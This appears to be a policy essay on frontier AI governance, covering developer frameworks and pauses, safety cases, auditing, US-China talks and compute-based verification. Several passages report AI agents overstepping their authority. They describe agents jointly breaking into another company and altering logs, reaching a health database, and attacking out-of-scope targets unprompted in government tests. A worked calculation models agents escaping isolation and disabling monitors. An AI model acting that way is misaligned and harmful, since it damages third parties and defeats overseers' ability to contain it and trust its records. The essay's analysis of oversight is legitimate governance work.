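The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for cyber capability. A "High" model removes existing bottlenecks to cyber-attacks, for example by automating an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target. A "Critical" model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on them from a general instruction. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it must also have them during development, and the framework calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified what adequate safeguards would be.

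On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra would reach Critical, and it paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls, Reuters reported. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning aimed at deployment. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). The company formally named Astra its first Critical model on 1 September and began releasing it two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers has access to the full capabilities.

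This sequence broadly fits the framework. OpenAI restricted development before it was sure of the classification, as a cautious reading of the policy would suggest. The company also decided for itself when the safeguards were sufficient. Under the framework, an internal advisory group reviews the evidence, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee can overrule the decision. In August, while OpenAI was applying the framework, Axios reported that the company was going to rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face incident.

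The break-in took place in July, weeks before OpenAI put any model at the Critical level, so the agents that cooperated to attack another company counted as less than Critical. This is a weakness in the design, because a threshold based on what a model can do to well-protected systems is a poor guide to how securely a developer must contain it. An agent can escape through an ordinary misconfiguration.

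#### Anthropic and the pledge to pause

In its original policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on published safety plans and regular risk reports.

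The case for changing the promise to bind only a clear leader is that a pause by one careful company may only let a less careful one get ahead. But this condition is very convenient for the company that applies it, and it gives the public little protection in a close race. Several developers release models of similar ability within weeks of each other, so any of them could say that it has no significant lead, and none would have to stop.

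Six months later Anthropic paused some work anyway. In a post on 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and suspended higher-risk training environments for several weeks. A company can evidently pause without having promised to, but this was a limited pause to fix security problems that had already embarrassed it. Giving up a new model because nobody knows how to make it safe is much harder.

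#### OpenAI's second pause

In late September OpenAI paused other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. Press accounts disagree about which incident prompted this. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only when confident that it had additional safeguards. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters.

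Shelving a flagship product is costly, so these decisions are good evidence that developers sometimes act on their own warnings. They are weaker evidence that the frameworks work, because OpenAI chose what to stop and how much improvement would be enough to restart, and outsiders have no published test against which to check its decision.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a specific use and setting. British regulators have long required them from operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. In September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce one before frontier training continues.

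A safety case shifts the burden of proof to the developer, who must stop training unless they can show why it is safe. A poor test therefore leaves the developer's argument incomplete. Under a threshold, training continues unless a test reveals danger, so a poor test works in the developer's favour.

In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and colleagues distinguish four ways a developer can argue that a system is safe: it is unable to cause a catastrophe, controls would prevent one, it is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or, for very advanced systems, credible AI advisers judge it safe. After July 2026, OpenAI could hardly say that its best agents were unable to break out of a test environment, so for cyber risks it would have to argue mainly that its controls would prevent a catastrophe.

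Suppose a developer plans a million training episodes and estimates that an agent will try to leave its isolated environment in one of every 10,000. That gives 100 attempts. If the isolation stops 99% of them and a monitor halts 95% of the rest, then

expected escapes = 1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.05

which is one escape in 20 such training runs. The calculation assumes that the monitor works equally well whether or not the isolation has failed. If an agent that gets past the isolation can also disable the monitor, the expected number of escapes is 1. A reviewer would therefore want to see tests of both defences against the same agent. The first estimate also needs scrutiny, because an agent may try to escape more often as it improves.

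Safety cases are harder to write for AI than for oil platforms. Oil platform engineers can draw on decades of failures to support their numbers, whereas an AI developer may be training the first model of its kind. Safety cases are still useful for AI, because a developer that couldn't estimate the number of attempts would at least have to admit it before the run, when stopping would waste the least. OpenAI's proposal would achieve much less if the company that wrote the case could also accept it.

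### Who judges the developers

Critics object that developers set the thresholds, run the tests and decide whether they have passed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the developer as both the creator of the technology and its main assessor. This is an obvious conflict of interest when a release could earn billions of dollars. Even an honest developer who wants to ship a product will tend to find a borderline result reassuring, and the 2026 revisions show how readily a company can reconsider a rule when following it becomes expensive.

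Defenders reply that only developers know how they trained a model, what their internal tests revealed and which safeguards are practical. If a legislature wrote the tests itself, they would probably be out of date within a year. Virkkunen's remark that companies don't always know what their agents are doing weakens this defence, but outsiders who depend on the company for logs and access usually know even less.

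Most defenders now accept some outside checking. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedded evaluators, who are third parties working inside the developer. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match this. An embedded evaluator could see warning signs during training, before an ordinary auditor who relies on annual reports. But the developer can restrict the evaluator's access, and a voluntary commitment doesn't give the evaluator any right to warn the public.

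The Illinois bill offers firmer protection. The auditor must have access to all materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, though the developer can restrict copying and require the auditor to read them on site. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the findings. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient.

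The Illinois auditor also has the narrow task of checking compliance with the law's requirements, including the developer's own framework. If Anthropic followed version 3.0 of its framework exactly, the auditor could give it a clean report without considering whether the company should have kept the pledge to pause.

Evaluators can address that kind of question more directly by testing the model itself. In September, Britain's AI Security Institute reported on a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* reports that the model completed an unrequested attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A filter that blocks users' requests doesn't address actions the model takes without being asked. The test couldn't establish how often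 Astra would carry out such attacks in ordinary use, with its safeguards on. The institute's findings became public 25 days after the release began.

METR and Redwood Research, whose review of the Hugging Face attack covered less than three weeks, couldn't determine whether OpenAI's training had encouraged the agents' behaviour. An investigator would need the training records and probably the ability to repeat parts of the run to find out, and only the developer can provide these.

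Outside testing has its own risks. The misconfigured network that let Claude reach real companies belonged to an outside evaluation partner, and one of Anthropic's first responses was to halt external cyber evaluations. Evaluators who handle the most capable models with reduced safeguards need the same containment as the developer.

Governments could make the checking more consistent. The White House accord names no common auditor or test method, although its signatories have agreed to meet and develop standards. A discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would have the federal government license the organisations that audit large developers, and Virginia has told officials to study a similar scheme. There is also little time for testing before a release. In a June 2026 order, President Trump asked developers for a month of access to advanced models before publication, down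 from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). A month may be enough to run established tests, but not to investigate a surprising result and persuade a company to delay its launch.

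## International proposals to slow or limit AGI

A developer that delays a launch on safety grounds may lose customers to one that doesn't, and its government can't make a foreign competitor wait. Proposals for agreements between states start from this problem. The argument for them usually has four steps:

1. The worst harms from very advanced AI would cross borders.
2. A company or country that slows down alone loses ground to the others.
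3. It also gains little safety, because someone else soon builds the same system.
4. A lasting slowdown therefore needs a joint commitment, and each party must be able to check that the others are keeping it.

Some harm already crosses borders, as when an American company's agent entered an Australian health database, though that intrusion was limited. The claim that a far more capable system would endanger everyone is a forecast, and governments that reject it have less reason to accept a treaty.

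Companies can also slow down alone for a while. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work in 2026, though only for limited periods and largely to repair their security. A pause of several years would be much harder to sustain. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped, another country might take a couple of years to catch up.

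Whether a joint commitment would hold depends on what each government believes about the danger. Suppose a government values winning the race at 10, a shared halt at 6 and a catastrophe at −100. If the other side keeps the agreement, then

value of cheating = (1 − p) × 10 − p × 100

where p is the chance that the winner's system causes a catastrophe. At 10%, cheating is worth −1, so the government does better to comply. At 1%, cheating is worth 8.9 and compliance only 6. The break-even point is about 3.6%. These values are invented, but they show what inspections can and can't do. Inspections can reassure a worried government that might otherwise race because it suspects its rival of racing. A government that isn't worried needs some other reason to comply, such as the threat of sanctions.

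### Prohibition

The best-known call for a ban is the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and control it, and until the public strongly supports building it. They define superintelligence as AI far beyond human ability, so the proposed ban doesn't directly cover AGI. A signatory writing in Asia Times stressed that the statement seeks a ban, unlike a 2023 open letter that requested a temporary pause.

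More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed the statement by the time the Center for AI Safety covered it in its newsletter. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, among the supporters. This range of supporters suggests that the idea isn't confined to one political camp. The statement doesn't specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, or how much public support would be enough.

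Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted a full agreement. They think developers are not on track to solve alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend) before someone builds superintelligence. They would therefore stop development before it reached an AGI that could automate AI research, because such a system might build its own successors very quickly.

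The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council, which could later admit other countries. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. The ban would start at a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, low enough to have blocked the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 operations. People could keep using existing models.

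Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have a years-long record of success and strong controls on misuse are in place, which might take decades. They accept that governments aren't ready to sign such an agreement, and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

### The ability to slow down

Other proposals would prepare for a slowdown without requiring one yet. On 29 July 2026, two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the South African newspaper Daily Maverick, they wanted countries to work together on the technology and institutions needed for a slowdown, in case one proved necessary.

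Dario Amodei made a similar case in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he set out three steps: evaluators working inside AI developers, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first. The other two depend on competitors and governments. Companies that agreed with each other to delay products might also break competition law unless a government authorised the arrangement.

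Governments that disagree about the danger can support this approach more easily than a ban, since a tool for counting chips or checking a training run is useful whatever they later decide. Its weakness is that nobody has to say in advance what would justify using the tools. A government could spend years building them and then, during a close race, keep putting off their use.

Daily Maverick notes that cynics attribute American companies' sudden interest in restraint to fear of falling behind China. That may be true of some executives, but it explains less about why employees signed, since a slowdown could interrupt their own work.

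### Dialogue and shared warning

In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to discuss the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. In the official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House calls the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two names mean the same thing, because American officials now use "super intelligence" for all AI.

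InfoCom, a Greek technology outlet, pointed out that the White House gave no start date for the incident channel and didn't specify which events it would cover. Two experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested different priorities. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected one trigger to be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm. The choice would matter in practice:

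| Event | Unauthorised access by an agent | Serious physical or economic harm |
|---|---|---|
| An American agent copies files from a Chinese health database | Yes | Probably not |
| An agent accidentally shuts down a hospital's network | Yes, if the hospital is in either country | Yes |
| Criminals use a chatbot's advice to damage a power station | No | Yes |
| An agent escapes a test but stays on its developer's own network | No | No |

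Neither trigger covers the last case, although it may be the most useful warning for anyone worried about losing control of AGI. A government would have to volunteer this information about its own companies, and a rival might use it to find weaknesses in their security.

Triolo also told VOA that both governments would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents to them. The United States has no general federal requirement of this kind. OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia, an ally, about an intrusion it had detected. A similar delay could leave US officials unaware of an incident they would otherwise report to Beijing over a hotline.

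The United Nations has a slower process that includes more countries. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts assess evidence without prescribing policy, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which plans to meet in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Both deal only with non-military AI. The panel has no power to limit anyone, but it could help governments agree on how large the risk is. Under the cheating formula, such agreement appears to be at least as important as inspections.

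*Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 expert report, proposed a special session on AGI, a global observatory, a certification system, a UN convention and a study of a possible UN agency. The report was prepared for the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a group of former Assembly presidents. An observatory could start work without an agreed definition of AGI, but a convention that imposed duties would need either a definition or a substitute measure such as training compute.

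### Refusal of limits, and the talks since September

President Trump wants American companies to stay ahead in AI. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he agreed to the incident channel in September but was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership. He repeated this position at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit* quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" but also saying that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

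His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, defends the same policy on security grounds. He argues that a technological lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that attackers already use, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A lead would help with that threat, but it does nothing about accidents at the leading company, where the Hugging Face attack began.

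Refusing global regulation hasn't ruled out narrower agreements. Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without them. In 2024 the two countries had agreed only on human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The source for the new commitment is Bessent, however, and the Chinese news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi had spoken more generally of ensuring "that AI remains under human control". Trump also said that both leaders wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He didn't explain how that fits with his speech the same day.

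China and the United States held their first round of talks on AI before the September summit, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). They promised to hold the next round by the end of November. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that it was set for 27 November, but it is unclear whether the meeting took place.

The two sides' plans for the November AI dialogue overlapped. Bessent hoped to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggested agreeing first on what counts as a major risk, and then on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen to a side that fails to report them. Three days before the planned date, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in the Chinese outlet Caixin that the governments should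 next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. None of these topics is a limit on AGI. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's modest results might be close to the most the relationship could bear.

### Verification through computing hardware

A ban on large training runs would need much closer checking than a hotline. Governments can't see an algorithm from outside a building, but training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which a small number of factories produce. Scher and colleagues would use this to verify compliance:

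1. Register the chips. Factories report new ones. Governments find existing ones through sales records, electricity use, intelligence and surprise inspections.
2. Concentrate them. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep the equipment in a monitored facility.
3. Report training runs. A developer needs approval for any run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations.
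4. Inspect the data centres. Inspectors check whether the chips are training a new model or only running an existing one. At first they need continuing physical access, but tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might later do some of this work.

The registry has to be nearly complete. Suppose factories have made 100,000 chips and inspectors can account for 98,000. If each of the missing 2,000 can sustain 10^15 operations a second, then

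time to reach the ban = 10^24 ÷ (2,000 × 10^15) = 500,000 seconds

or just under six days. The world has far more than 100,000 such chips, so even a much smaller percentage could hide a banned run. This is why Scher and colleagues reject the easier option of registering only new chips. What matters is how many unmonitored chips exist, however small their share of the total.

Current policy may make such a registry harder to build. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said China had ordered few of the chips it could still buy because it was trying to develop its own. If it succeeds, the registry will need reliable records from Chinese factories too. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* reports that the United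 States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains a day before the new restrictions. The group could help track chips, but China would hardly trust a registry run by countries that restrict its supply.

### What hardware checks would miss

Better algorithms weaken any limit based on compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 operations today would fall below the ban's 10^24 threshold in about two years and escape monitoring in a little over six. Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required compute by a factor of 7.2.

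For this reason the draft would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence. Inspectors would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. This is more practical because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But if agents do much of the research, inspectors will depend on computer records, which the agents might tamper with, as agents did with logs in the Hugging Face attack.

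A developer could also spread training over many small sites. A group of 16 chips, at the same speed as before, would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations. Ten such groups together would need about 72 days if they lost no time exchanging data, and would cost roughly $5 million. Each site would look legal on its own. In practice slow connections would lengthen the run, but the method works at smaller scales. In 2024 Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens across three continents. By the standard estimate, the training run took 6 × 10^22 operations, and the draft would have required the company to report it.

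The hardest gap to close is that limits on training don't cover models that already exist. A better harness can make an existing model much more capable, as GPT-6 Astra's results showed. A training ban that began the day before the attack on Hugging Face wouldn't have stopped it, because the agents involved already existed. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once a model can cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research, rules must cover its use as well as its training, which requires more intrusive controls. They wrote in 2025 that their agreement would probably work if governments adopted it soon, but each new generation of models makes that condition harder to meet.

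### Power, lost benefits and countries without a frontier developer

An authority that tracks chips, approves training and watches researchers could abuse its power. Scher and colleagues agree, but argue that superintelligence would concentrate power far more, perhaps in the hands of one to ten people at a private company. To limit abuse by the authority, they suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries. Their comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is near, but if it is decades away or impossible, people would live under surveillance without having avoided a greater harm.

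A halt would also delay medicines, scientific discoveries and cheaper services. The draft would allow existing models and safe, specialised systems such as self-driving cars, so the loss would be smaller at first than the word "halt" suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor's view that society adopts new technology slowly is usually an argument against emergency measures, but here it weakens the objection to a short halt. If hospitals will need ten years to make good use of today's models, they would lose relatively little from a two-year halt in training. A halt of several decades is harder to defend, because people would eventually miss treatments that would otherwise have arrived in their lifetimes.

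Most countries have no frontier AI developer and little influence over the countries that do. Daily Maverick's contributors point out that African governments depend on foreign computing power and have limited control over how suppliers update, audit or withdraw AI systems. In September, South Africa and 21 other countries issued a declaration on keeping AI under human control, but the major AI powers didn't sign it.

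The MIRI draft would give these countries security and access to computing for permitted uses, and those that refused to join could face sanctions. It lets only a few parties change the agreement so that the council can act quickly. A country such as South Africa would therefore accept limits on its future industry without much say in when they ended. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that China has called for a central UN role. That would give such countries a voice, but it would also make fast decisions harder and wouldn't by itself give them any chips.

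### Agents that act across borders

Ordinary agents raise international problems that have little to do with AGI. In *Shaping global governance of AI agents*, an article for the Brookings Institution, Signé and Yee Amezaga focus on how agents strain existing models of governance and what practical oversight should look like. Those questions are separate from whether anyone should build a more capable system.

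Suppose a Canadian traveller uses an American company's agent, which mistakenly cancels 30 other guests' bookings at a hotel in Japan. The hotel needs to know that an agent was responsible, reach someone who can stop it, get the agent's log and recover its losses. Guidance for deployers covers most of these needs within one organisation or country. But a Japanese regulator can't easily inspect a server in the United States, and the agent's identity is useful only if the hotel's software can read it.

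Governments could adapt existing arrangements. Countries that belong to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime keep a contact point open 24 hours a day and can ask one another to preserve computer data before someone deletes it. The convention serves criminal investigations, and the hotel's problem may be an accident, so governments would need a civil equivalent. Shared formats for agents' identities and logs would also help.

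Such cooperation can start with a few countries. Agencies from six countries published joint guidance on agents without needing China's agreement, and a Canadian bank that follows it is safer even if nobody else does. If Japan and Canada agreed to preserve each other's logs, the hotel would benefit from the first day. A ban on training superintelligence, however, could fail if someone used 2,000 chips in a country that never signed.
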